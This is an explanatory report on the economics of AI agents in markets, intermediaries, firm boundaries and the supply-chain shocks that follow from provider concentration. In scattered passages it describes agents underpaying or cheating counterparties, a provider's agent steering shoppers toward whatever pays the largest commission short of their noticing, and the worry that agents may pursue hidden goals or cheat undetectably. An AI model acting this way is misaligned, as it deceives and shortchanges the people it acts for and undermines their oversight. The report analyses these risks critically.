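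The agents developed patterns that nobody had programmed. Agents based on some models came to do more work than they commissioned, while others did the reverse. Far more pairs hired each other than the roughly 8% expected by chance. Agents that paid their contractors more fully also tended to end up richer. Good contractors may have preferred to work for them, or the agents may have paid more because they were richer.

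Liu and colleagues then changed one rule or instruction at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents can see which model family the other agent belongs to | They trade mostly within their own family, and neither quality nor wealth improves |
| The market replaces agents six times as fast | Quality and wealth both fall |
| Agents have instructions to be honest or collaborative | Payment problems do not consistently decrease |

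The first result is a warning to regulators who want agents to identify themselves, because disclosure split trade in this market into separate groups, though it may also help hold someone responsible. The last result differs from what happened in the repair markets, where one sentence nearly ended the cheating. One possible reason is that an honest agent can still underpay if it misjudges the work.

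The experiment also shows that agents have transaction costs of their own. Bidding, choosing a contractor and judging the work use computing time, and single-task contracts did not earn enough to cover that expense. For example, if arranging a deal costs 40 cents and each task yields a margin of 10 cents, a contract for one task loses 30 cents, but a contract for ten makes 60. Liu and colleagues therefore put ten similar tasks in each contract.

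### When asking costs almost nothing

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect lower transaction costs, as Hadfield and Koh do, but also new obstacles. These include prices that sellers deliberately make hard to compare and *congestion*, in which too many messages compete for limited attention. Congestion arises because sending a message is much easier than completing a deal.

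Suppose 100 people look for work at 100 firms, and each firm has time to read five applications properly. When an application takes an evening to write, each person applies to the five firms that suit her best, and each firm receives about five applications and reads them all.

Now one person gets an agent that writes applications for free and sends one to every firm. Each firm receives about six applications and reads five, so more than 80 firms read hers. A single-agent aggregate model would multiply this by 100 and predict over 8,000 readings, but the firms can read only 500 applications between them. If everyone uses such an agent, each firm receives 100 applications and reads five at random. Each person still gets five readings on average, but from random firms instead of the ones that suit her best.

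No applicant can escape this by sending fewer applications. Someone who goes back to sending five has only a 5% chance of being read at each firm, for an average of 0.25 applications read in total. Each extra application is an externality, because it takes the sender no effort and lowers everyone else's chances.

Firms could respond with agents that read all 100 applications. If those agents judged well, firms would choose from a larger pool than they had at the start, and both sides might be better off. But the agents might not judge well. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, agents often chose worse from 100 options than from three. Interviews would also remain scarce, and a firm might use them on people who would turn the job down, because an application that takes no effort no longer shows that the applicant wants the job.

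A small fee or a limit on applications could restore that information, because people would apply only where they had a good chance or a strong interest. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for many websites, introduced a similar option that lets site owners charge AI crawlers for access to their pages. A fee for job applications would be harder to set, because an amount that deters a careless agent with a wealthy principal could also keep out an unemployed person who is well suited to the job.

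## Platforms, brokers and agent providers as intermediaries

A recruiter who read all 100 applications and passed on the best five would relieve much of the congestion described at the end of the last section. Recruiters, estate agents, online marketplaces and payment networks are all intermediaries. AI agents could put some of them out of business by making it easy for buyers and sellers to deal directly. But the companies that supply the agents also stand between buyers and sellers, and they may end up with more power than the intermediaries they replace.

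### What middlemen do

For the shopper in Ohio, an online marketplace finds shops that sell winter coats, removes those that cheat, and makes the rest describe sizes and delivery times in the same way. It also decides who is right if a coat arrives torn, and refunds her if one never arrives.

A hub also reduces the number of links between buyers and sellers. If 1,000 buyers and 200 sellers all deal directly, they need 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 links. If each has one account with a hub, they need 1,000 + 200 = 1,200. If setting up each link takes a dollar's worth of someone's time, the hub saves $198,800. If agents cut that cost to one cent, the hub saves only $1,988, so its users would pay far less for it.

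In 1987 Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky modelled middlemen who neither improve a good nor know more about it than anyone else. Buyers and sellers meet at random, and a middleman earns a margin only if he meets traders faster than they meet each other. Suppose waiting costs a buyer and a seller $1 a day each, and they need 20 days to find each other on their own but only five through a broker. The broker saves them $30 in total and can charge up to that amount. If AI agents cut the direct search to six days, the broker can charge at most $2.

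Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole's 2003 model of *two-sided platforms* helps explain which side pays. A card network is one such platform, because it needs both shoppers who carry the card and shops that accept it. In the model, the number of transactions depends on the number of buyers multiplied by the number of sellers, so how a platform splits its fee between the two sides matters as well as the total.

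Suppose a platform collects $8 per sale. Without fees it would have 1,000 buyers and 200 sellers. It loses 100 buyers for each dollar it charges buyers, and ten sellers for each dollar it charges sellers.

| Fee to buyer | Fee to seller | Buyers | Sellers | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $4 | 600 | 160 | 96,000 |
| $0 | $8 | 1,000 | 120 | 120,000 |
| −$1 | $9 | 1,100 | 110 | 121,000 |

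Moving the whole fee to sellers creates a quarter more possible pairs, and paying buyers a dollar creates slightly more than that. This is one reason shoppers rarely pay to use a marketplace, though they may pay indirectly if sellers raise their prices to cover the fee.

### The case for doing without them

*The Coasean Singularity?* is named after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs shape how people organise economic activity. Shahidi and colleagues point out that these costs consist largely of human work, which agents may be able to do very cheaply. They expect people to adopt agents first where they already rely on brokers or large platforms, as in housing and recruitment. Someone who buys a home once a decade faces professionals who handle sales every week, and an agent that draws on millions of past sales could narrow that gap in experience.

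By reducing the effort of communication, agents could also make it easier to leave an intermediary. A customer may stay with an expensive tax adviser because explaining her finances to a new one would take an afternoon. An agent that already knows her finances could brief ten advisers in seconds. If the advisers have agents too, she can make requests that a platform's standard forms don't allow, which makes those forms less useful. Platforms that survive may have to cut their fees because customers can switch more easily.

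Shahidi and colleagues note that price differences between online shops largely persisted, although many economists had similarly expected easy comparison on the internet to eliminate them. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices. A shopper who finds exactly the coat she wants is less willing to accept another, so the seller can charge more for it. Agents that are very good at matching shoppers with products could strengthen this effect.

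### Search gets cheap, but trust does not

Agents reduce the cost of some of a middleman's jobs much more than others.

| Job | What agents make cheaper | What remains costly |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Reading and comparing offers | Telling honest offers from false ones |
| Setting standards | Translating between formats | Agreeing what "waterproof" means |
| Vouching | Checking records and reviews | Keeping records that cheats cannot fake |
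| Settling disputes | Collecting evidence | Making the loser pay |
| Carrying risk | Estimating likely losses | Holding enough money to cover them |

Suppose a shop can take $120 for a coat and send nothing. The buyer can refuse to return, but that threat won't stop the shop if her future purchases are worth only $5 to it. A marketplace can cut the shop off from 1,000 such buyers, which would cost it $5,000. Agents could make the same threat by sharing reports of bad sellers, but they would still need an intermediary to keep those reports and remove the false ones.

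Fake identities make this harder. In a *Sybil attack*, one person creates many identities to gain influence, for example to post many reviews of their own shop. Shahidi and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder to detect when agents act for people. A platform can require everyone to log in, but a person it bans can open another account. Another approach is to prove that each account belongs to a different human. The World Foundation does this with iris scans, but this would help only if a very large number of people took part.

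Cheap search can therefore make a good filter more valuable. If an agent checks shops one at a time until it finds an honest one, the average cost is roughly:

Cost of finding an honest shop = cost of one check / share of shops that are honest

In a market with 200 honest shops and 50 fake ones, 80% of the shops are honest. If each check costs 50 cents, finding an honest shop costs about 63 cents on average. If software makes fake shops easy to create and their number rises to 1,800, the honest share falls to 10% and the average cost rises to $5. A trustworthy list of honest shops becomes eight times as valuable. To offset the extra fakes, agents would have to cut the cost of a check to about 6 cents. They may also have to get better at using long lists, since many of the agents in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market chose worse when given longer ones.

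### Three possible structures

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that shoppers bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. Muse is the first kind, and Amazon's shopping assistant is the second. A platform's agent can use information that outsiders lack, but it may favour the platform or ignore shops elsewhere. A shopper's own agent can compare shops across the web, but a platform may slow it down or block it.

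The market could develop in three directions, depending on who controls access to buyers.

| | Open trade between agents | Closed platforms with their own agents | Agent providers as gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who earns the margin | Mostly buyers and sellers, with small fees for services such as payment | The platform, from sellers' fees and advertising | The provider, from commissions, subscriptions or advertising |
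| Who can steer choices | Sellers that mislead agents, and whoever runs the directory | The platform | The provider |
| If a hub fails | Trade continues unless agents share a payment or identity service | Trade on that platform stops | The provider's users lose their route to every seller |

The market of 1,000 buyers and 200 sellers has 200,000 possible buyer-seller pairs. If one shop's agent fails in an open market, 1,000 of those pairs disappear. If a platform that hosts half the sellers fails, 100,000 disappear, but every buyer can still reach the other 100 sellers. If an agent provider that serves 800 buyers fails, 160,000 disappear and those buyers cannot reach any seller through an agent. They can still shop by hand, as long as shops keep websites that people can use.

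A market in which every agent can trade with every other may still depend on a single provider. If all 1,200 agents in such a market pay through the same wallet or run on the same base model, a failure of that wallet or model can stop the whole market.

### A free agent that earns a commission

Human brokers often take a percentage of the sale. Shahidi and colleagues doubt that AI agents can command such fees, because software costs almost nothing to copy. An agent could still charge more for important deals if more computing made it noticeably better at them. Otherwise, providers may give agents away and earn money from advertising or bundled products, as search engines and social networks do. A provider paid by sellers has a reason to engage in *steering*, recommending what pays the provider instead of what suits the buyer.

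Suppose a free agent finds four coats. The buyer's gain is what a coat is worth to her minus its price.

| Coat | Buyer's gain | Loss compared with A | Provider's commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $36 | $4 | $6 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $12 |
| D | $15 | $25 | $18 |

The provider wants the largest commission that will not drive the buyer away. If she would notice a loss of $3 and leave, it recommends A. If she notices only losses of $8 or more, it recommends B and she loses $4. With a threshold of $20, it recommends C and she loses $10. If she never notices, she gets D. (This assumes that losing a customer costs the provider more than $18.)

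How far an agent can steer a shopper without detection depends on how easily the shopper can compare products. Anyone can spot a higher price for an identical coat, but a slightly thinner lining is harder to notice. Shahidi and colleagues observe that someone selling a home mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of features. A buyer's agent therefore has more room to steer undetected than a seller's agent. Shoppers who let an agent do all their searching may also stop seeing the alternatives that would show them they got a worse deal.

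If sellers don't react, multiplying the loss from one user's agent by the number of users gives a good estimate of the total. A million users who lose $4 on each of 20 purchases a year lose $80 million a year between them. The losses don't cancel out, because the same commercial rule causes all of them.

But the maker of coat A can win back its customers by offering a $7 commission. The agent then recommends A, and a tester who checks its recommendations will find nothing wrong. The commission adds $7 to the maker's cost per coat, though, and the maker may raise its price to cover it. If other makers do the same, the agent's advice can be perfect while everyone pays more, including people who shop without an agent.

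Sellers already pay heavily to reach buyers. According to Adobe figures in Search Engine Journal, paid search accounted for 31.5% of US online revenue on Cyber Monday 2026, and affiliates and partners, including social media influencers, accounted for another 25.1%. These shares suggest how much money could move to agent providers, though they don't show that anyone bought the wrong product.

### Amazon against Perplexity

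An agent can compare shops only if they give it access. The main legal test of this access concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. The browser's assistant can log in to a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them.

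Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It called Perplexity's AI shopping assistant a security risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs", as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports. Amazon could have both motives.

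On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. She relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity appealed, and Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and others supported it in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

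The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Comet's assistant sends pictures of the shopper's screen to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, but only the shopper's own browser contacts Amazon. The court therefore held that the shopper, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, and that the assistant is a tool. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals. It added that a ban would "impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

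The ruling does not give agents a general right to access online stores. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the court left other claims open, including claims for damages. The result might also differ for an agent that contacts a store from its provider's servers. In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves shoppers, since Amazon might be able to sue them instead if they are the ones who access the store.

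The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relied more on contract law than on hacking law. On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that a judge had narrowed the amended case but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. That decision does not establish that Perplexity broke the law.

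Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, on 20 September without waiting for a final judgment. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent uses login details from secure storage and cannot see passwords.

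Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, describe the conflict more generally. A platform sees an outside agent as profiting from its listings and reviews without helping to pay for them, while the agent provider may see a block as an attempt to monopolise customers. The researchers expect the argument to move from whether agents should have access to what the terms should be, including whether providers must pay for platforms' data. Too little payment could discourage platforms from maintaining good data, while overly strict limits on access could reduce competition.

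### Protocols, fees and sales so far

Agents from different companies can trade directly only if they follow common technical rules, called *protocols*. Google's Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents exchange messages, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to outside tools and data. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a buyer digitally signs a "mandate", such as permission to buy one coat for up to $150. A shop or payment company can then check that an order matches what the buyer allowed. The mandate proves that the buyer authorised the purchase, but not that the coat is well made or that the agent compared enough shops.

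That month OpenAI and Stripe also introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets shops take orders inside ChatGPT while remaining responsible for delivery and returns. OpenAI said that shops would pay a small fee on each completed purchase and shoppers would pay nothing, the split favoured in the Rochet-Tirole example. It also said that products with the in-chat checkout would get no preference in search results. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT could consider whether a shop offered that checkout. This need not harm buyers, since an easy checkout is useful to them, but it can be hard to tell whether a shop is preferred for the buyer's convenience or to steer the sale.

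Amazon has long charged sellers in most categories between 8% and 15% of the sale price. Agents could push these fees down by sending shoppers to cheaper sites, but only if sellers charge less there. Suppose a platform takes 15% of a $120 coat, which leaves the seller $102. On a site that takes 5%, the seller could charge about $107 and earn the same. If the first platform punishes sellers for offering lower prices elsewhere, an agent that searches the whole web will find the coat at $120 everywhere.

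Shoppers accuse Amazon of a practice like this in a lawsuit over prices on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces. PYMNTS's *Amazon Faces Class Action Over Alleged Price Inflation on Walmart, eBay* reports that a federal judge has allowed some of them to sue as a group. Amazon denies breaking competition law, and the judge has not ruled on whether it did.

Measurements of AI traffic show rapid growth but do not agree on how valuable the visitors are.

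| Source of data | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Revenue per visit from AI links, Cyber Monday | 103% above other visits, compared with 35% above in 2025 |
| Shopify | AI-referred visits and orders, Black Friday weekend | Visits 5.8 times and orders 6.6 times the 2025 level |
| Quantum Metric | Share of AI-referred visits that led to a purchase, five days before Cyber Monday | 3.01%, compared with 3.82% for all visits |

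The Adobe figures come from Search Engine Journal and the others from etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026). Shopify's two figures imply that orders per visit rose by about 14%. Adobe and Quantum Metric measured different days and probably different shops, so both may be right. The growth rate Adobe reported for AI visits fell from 670% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, though growth usually slows as the base gets larger. None of these figures measures what agent providers earn.

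### Consolidation or decentralisation

The cost of training large models is one reason to expect a few companies to dominate the market for agents. Shahidi and colleagues say that if successful agent providers need to own their models, this market will probably become as concentrated as the market for models. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta can also offer agents to the huge numbers of users they already have. A provider with more users sees more purchases and complaints, so it can learn sooner which shops are reliable, which attracts more users. Open protocols may not prevent concentration. Anyone can run an email server, but a few companies handle most people's email. The web also seemed to be decentralising trade in the late 1990s, before large platforms came to dominate it.

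The information an agent holds about its user can make it harder for her to switch to another. After two years it may have stored her sizes, budget, allergies and past returns, which a new agent would have to collect again. That information also gives the provider power over her privacy. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* describes a lawsuit in which two users allege that Comet kept recording the addresses of sites they visited after they had turned collection off. The suit was days old at the end of November 2026, and the claims remain unproven.

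The same ease of communication could decentralise the market. If a shopper can tell a new agent everything it needs in a minute, even a provider with most of the market must treat her well. She can also compare advice from several agents, so she would notice smaller losses from steering. Copying software costs little, so rivals can enter without training their own model if developers sell access to theirs. Small shops may gain because an agent can read an unknown coat maker's site as easily as a famous one's. Shopify reports that orders from new customers were almost twice as common through AI channels as through other online channels. But Shopify sells services to small shops, and this figure does not show whether those customers will come back.

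Markets can also decentralise while keeping some middlemen. Shoppers might buy reviews from one company, insurance from another and payment from a third, instead of getting them all from one marketplace. An agent could arrange this for each purchase, which would be too much trouble for a person buying a coat. Competition between these smaller intermediaries could keep their fees low, and a failure of one would affect only part of each deal.

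The two forecasts may come true for different services that intermediaries provide. Matching has become cheap enough for many companies to do, while enforcement and insurance still favour firms with many customers and a lot of money. How much power agent providers gain will depend heavily on whether users can take their preferences and purchase history to a competitor. If they can, a provider with 80% of shoppers could lose them quickly after raising its commissions, but otherwise it could steer what they buy as long as they didn't notice.

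## The boundaries of firms and the shocks that pass between them

A coat maker can pay outside companies for its product photographs, payroll and customer service, or have its own staff do the work. Choices like these determine how large firms are and how much they depend on one another. AI agents could change both, and could also leave thousands of firms relying on the same few suppliers of models and computing power.

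### Why firms exist

In a market, people respond to prices, but a worker inside a firm changes department because a manager tells him to. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why managers direct so much production. He answered that using the market is costly, because a buyer has to discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Employment replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This suits work whose details the employer can't specify in advance.

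Management has costs too. As a firm takes on more work, each extra task becomes harder to organise and managers make more mistakes. According to Coase, a firm therefore grows until managing one more task costs as much as paying an outsider to do it.

Agents can lower both the cost of using outside suppliers and the cost of managing work inside a firm. Suppose it costs a coat maker t dollars to find, negotiate with and check an outside supplier for any task, and m × n dollars to manage the nth task in-house. If the work itself costs the same either way, the firm keeps t/m tasks in-house.

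| | Before agents | Agents help with buying | Agents also help with managing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of using the market, per task | $100 | $40 | $30 |
| Cost of managing the nth task inside | $1.00 × n | $0.80 × n | $0.20 × n |
| Tasks kept inside | 100 | 50 | 150 |

Coase noted in a footnote that if the telephone reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of organising work within a firm, firms would get smaller. If both costs fell by the same percentage, firm size would not change. The same technology can therefore halve a firm at first and later make it larger than it was at the start, if its relative effect on the two costs changes.

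The internet seems to have led companies to outsource some work they once did themselves. Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?* gives payroll as an example. In 1937 a company would have had to look for contractors in the phone book and ask around about their reputations, so using its own payroll department was easier. By 2007 it could arrange outside payroll services online.

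### When cheap search is not enough

Suppose a supplier spends $50,000 on a mould for one coat maker's zips, and the mould is worth $5,000 to anyone else. The coat maker can threaten to leave unless the price falls, and the supplier can threaten to stop deliveries just before winter. An agent could find a hundred other zip makers in seconds, but none would have the mould.

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) calls this problem *asset specificity*. Simple market contracts usually work well when the assets involved are generic. As buyer and supplier come to depend on each other, doing the work inside one firm becomes more advantageous, because no contract can cover every disturbance. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) applies this theory to business software. The theory predicts that firms will build highly specific programs and buy generic ones,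 and the evidence broadly supports this.

Agents could change which products firms buy. *Going Headless?* (2026) considers companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as accounting and law. Suppose such a product costs $1,000 a month and its parts cost $600 separately. A customer that needs $700 worth of staff time to connect the parts will buy the complete product. If an agent can connect them for $100, the customer will buy the parts instead and pay extra only for whatever the agent can't easily assemble.

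*The Headless Firm* (2026) also predicts that agents will shrink firms, but unevenly. Moving a company's main records to another system is expensive, so work that depends on those records may stay where it is. An agent could also become a specific asset if a firm spent a year correcting it and connecting it to the firm's systems.

Williamson also acknowledges that transaction costs got a bad reputation because economists could use them to explain anything after the fact. The claim that agents reduce transaction costs carries the same risk, because economists can't use it to predict the size of firms without also measuring how agents affect the cost of management.

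### Companies made of agents

Hadfield and Koh ask what would stop a company run by agents from growing without limit. Many of the usual limits on a firm's size come from people. A manager can explain only so much of what she knows, and most employees would rather work less. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, developers may be able to train them not to shirk, and a firm can give every copy what one copy has learned. If these advantages make each additional unit cheaper to produce, the market will tend to concentrate. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one of a few large firms, each operating in many industries.

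This argument works only if the agents do what the firm wants. Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that developers can't be sure what goals an agent is pursuing, and that agents may cheat in ways people can't detect. A firm with 10,000 agents might need so much supervision that Coase's rising cost of management would return.

Cooperation between agents is another difficulty. People in an organisation rely heavily on informal understandings. A designer who helps the sales team before a deadline expects help in return. An agent rewarded only for the number of customers it serves gains nothing by helping another agent, which has no way to return the favour. Hadfield and Koh suggest that firms might need internal records or a kind of money for their agents. They also cite an experiment in which learning agents cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with one another. But formal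 contracts leave gaps, which is one reason people form firms.

A firm must also decide who checks whose work. Hadfield and Koh describe a result by the economist Zhong for tasks in which the right action is known but someone may carry it out wrongly. Each checker gets a score:

Score = chance of correcting an existing error / chance of introducing a new one

The checker with the highest score should go last, where the score is the percentage of errors a checker corrects divided by the percentage of correct invoices it spoils. Suppose 20% of invoices contain an error. An agent corrects 60% of errors but spoils 10% of correct invoices, so its score is 6. A clerk corrects 40% and spoils 2%, for a score of 20. If the clerk goes last, 11.3% of invoices end up wrong, compared with 14.1% if the agent does. If the agent spoiled only 1%, its score would be 60 and it should go last, even if people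 were uncomfortable with that.

One way to assign responsibility when an agent causes harm is to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control, and that someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" will not foresee much of what it does. Another way is to treat agents as legal persons, as the law treats corporations. An agent could then be sued in its own name, but it would need assets that a court could seize.

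*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that the organisation that carries out a task may not be the one that has to defend the result. For example, if a rented agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop must answer to the customer, but the agent's supplier may own the records that explain the refusal. A shop might therefore handle refunds itself even if an outside agent would be cheaper.

### Smaller teams and fewer freelancers

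Early evidence suggests that AI helps people start businesses with fewer colleagues. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examines more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products. After the release of ChatGPT, launches rose 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. By 2025, launches by one person had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. The shift was largest in categories that teams had dominated, such as financial technology.

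Many of the new products were brief experiments that received no update within a year, and teams' share of the highest-ranked products increased. AI may therefore have made it easier to launch a product without making it much easier for one person to build a very good one. Because teams could use ChatGPT too, the comparison shows how much more solo launches grew than team launches, not how many launches AI caused. A product launch also doesn't necessarily mean that a new firm was formed.

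*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares the number of new small and large firms in areas with different access to generative AI. It argues that AI can replace some of the specialists a new company would otherwise have to hire.

The INSEAD working paper *AI-Native Firms* compares American startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI startups had 25% fewer workers, and their shares of managers and entry-level staff were each about 15% lower. Investors valued the two groups similarly, which suggests that the AI startups had more value per worker, although a startup's valuation depends largely on what investors hope it will earn.

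These startups have fewer staff, but they are not necessarily smaller in Coase's sense, because he measured a firm by the transactions it organises, not by its employees. A startup that replaces an outside design agency with two employees and an AI tool has brought work inside. If it replaces ten of its own support staff with an agent run by another company, it has moved work outside. Headcount rises in the first case and falls in the second, but it would not change at a firm that replaced the agency without hiring anyone, even though that firm had also brought work inside.

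Outsourcing data have a similar problem. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used payment records from an American expense-management company to track firms' spending from 2021 to 2025. Firms that had relied most on online freelancers cut that spending after ChatGPT's release and adopted AI sooner. For each dollar they cut, they spent only about three cents more on AI providers.

Stevens interprets this as a large cost saving. Some of it may be, but the payment records don't show who did the work afterwards. If an employee now writes product descriptions with AI, her time is part of the cost, and work has moved into the firm even though more of the firm's money goes to an AI supplier. The firm may also have stopped ordering some of the work. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a survey of such data, Babina (2026) warns that measures of in-house AI capability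 and of outsourcing can lead to different conclusions.

### One supplier and 10,000 firms

Whatever happens to the size of firms, their links to suppliers can turn one company's trouble into a problem for the whole economy. If firms' ups and downs are independent, the volatility of total output is:

Volatility of the total = σ × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

σ is the volatility of each firm, and w is a firm's weight, or how strongly a change in its productivity affects total output. Under Hulten's theorem, which the section on single-agent models introduced, the weight equals the firm's sales divided by GDP.

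With 10,000 equal firms, each with a weight of 1/10,000 and a volatility of 10%, the total varies by 0.1%. A single supplier with a weight of 0.1 and the same volatility adds 1%, ten times as much as all the others together.

Economists long assumed that real economies resembled the first case, so shocks to single firms or industries could not cause recessions. In *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) showed when this assumption fails. In their model, each industry uses labour and the products of other industries, and whether the assumption holds depends on how unequal the industries are as suppliers.

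The extreme case is a star, in which one industry supplies all the others. If labour accounts for half of production costs, a 10% fall in the productivity of that industry's workers lowers total output by about 5%, whether the economy has 100 industries or a million. If every industry is instead equally important as a supplier, shocks average out as quickly as they would without any links. This holds regardless of the number of links, even in a ring, where each industry supplies only the next one.

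Most economies lie between these extremes. When all industries are equally important suppliers, dividing the economy into 100 times as many industries cuts its volatility by a factor of ten. Using American data for 1972 to 2002, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that volatility falls more slowly than 1/n^0.15, where n is the number of industries. Even at that rate, 100 times as many industries would only halve volatility. The data predate cloud computing and describe industries rather than firms, so they can't show how much today's firms depend on particular AI suppliers.

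A firm's failure can also affect its indirect customers. Suppose a cloud company's only customer is a model developer that supplies 1,000 shops. The cloud company's failure could affect all 1,000 shops, even though it sells directly to none of them. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also measure how important an industry's customers are as suppliers. In the American data, this measure was even more unequal across industries than the number and size of direct links.

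A firm may want its rivals to survive if they share suppliers. In November 2008, the head of Ford asked the US Senate to help General Motors and Chrysler. The three companies shared so many suppliers and dealers that the collapse of either rival could have disrupted Ford's production within days or even hours.

### Why a large failure costs more than its share

A supplier's sales are a good guide to its importance only when shocks are small. Electricity makes up a small share of most firms' costs, but a firm that loses all its electricity can lose nearly all its output. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend Hulten's theorem to such cases:

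Change in output ≈ w × shock + ½ × (change in w per unit of shock) × shock²

If customers can't easily replace a product, they spend a larger share of their money on it when it becomes scarce. Its weight therefore rises during a bad shock and falls during a good one, which makes losses larger and gains smaller than the first term predicts. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that such effects almost tripled the damage the 1970s oil shocks did to world output.

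Suppose AI services have a weight of 1% and other inputs can't be adjusted in time. If A is the share of AI services still available, a standard formula for output as a fraction of its normal level is:

Output = [0.99 + 0.01 × A^((θ − 1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ − 1))

θ measures how easily firms can replace AI services with something else.

| Fall in AI services | Loss using the 1% weight alone | Loss if hard to replace (θ = 0.5) | Loss if easy to replace (θ = 2) |
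|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 0.90% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 50% | 1.8% |

How easily firms can find a replacement hardly matters in a small disruption, but in an almost complete failure it changes the loss from less than 2% to half of all output. These losses last only as long as the failure. Halving output for one day would reduce the year's output by about 0.14%, and firms could make up some of that the next day.

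### Few providers and two outages

The market for AI models is concentrated, especially for consumer use. In the figures Kohli used, one provider has about 80% of worldwide chatbot use, while business spending is more evenly divided among providers. Synergy Research Group estimated Amazon's share of the cloud computing market at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13% in the third quarter of 2025.

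A provider can dominate its market and still have little weight in the whole economy. With 80% of a market worth 0.5% of GDP, its weight is only 0.4%, so a small drop in its productivity would barely affect the economy. The greater danger is a sudden, almost complete failure. Two outages in late 2025 are examples of what this can look like.

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services including Snapchat, Signal, the payment app Venmo and Perplexity. Amazon traced the fault to two copies of a program that updates internet addresses, which interfered with each other and left the address of a widely used database service blank. Amazon restored the database in about three hours, but took more than 11 further hours to restore other services that depended on it. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies, although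 updates to and from Virginia were delayed.

On 18 November 2025 a fault at the web-traffic company Cloudflare made ChatGPT, Claude and X unavailable to many users. A file used to detect bots had doubled in size and exceeded a limit in Cloudflare's software. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and all systems were normal in just under six. Switching from ChatGPT's website to Claude's did little good because both relied on Cloudflare. Many of Cloudflare's customers couldn't easily switch away from it either, because the fault also stopped them from logging in to change their settings.

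Both outages ended within a day, and neither began with an AI model. They show how many services can depend on one supplier, but not how much output the economy lost.

### If firms can switch quickly

Dependence on a model provider may be less dangerous than the provider's market share suggests. A firm can often switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code, and some software switches automatically when a provider fails. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, reports that businesses use several AI providers at once, probably because earlier technologies locked them in. If a coat maker can move its customer-service agent to another model in a minute, the failure of one provider is closer to the last column of the table than to the column before it.

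But *Contested Ground* also finds that the market is more concentrated further up the supply chain. Two models that run in the same data centre are poor substitutes for each other during an outage. An agent may also behave differently on another model, so a shop that has tested its refund rules on only one might prefer to close the service for an hour rather than switch.

Spare capacity is a further limit. Suppose one provider handles 80 of every 100 requests, and its rivals handle the other 20 and have room for five more. A shop that tests its backup on an ordinary day will find that it works, but that doesn't show that every shop could switch at once. If the large provider fails and all its customers switch together, the rivals can serve only five of the 80 requests. They might serve more by answering more slowly or using smaller models, but they couldn't quickly build new data centres.

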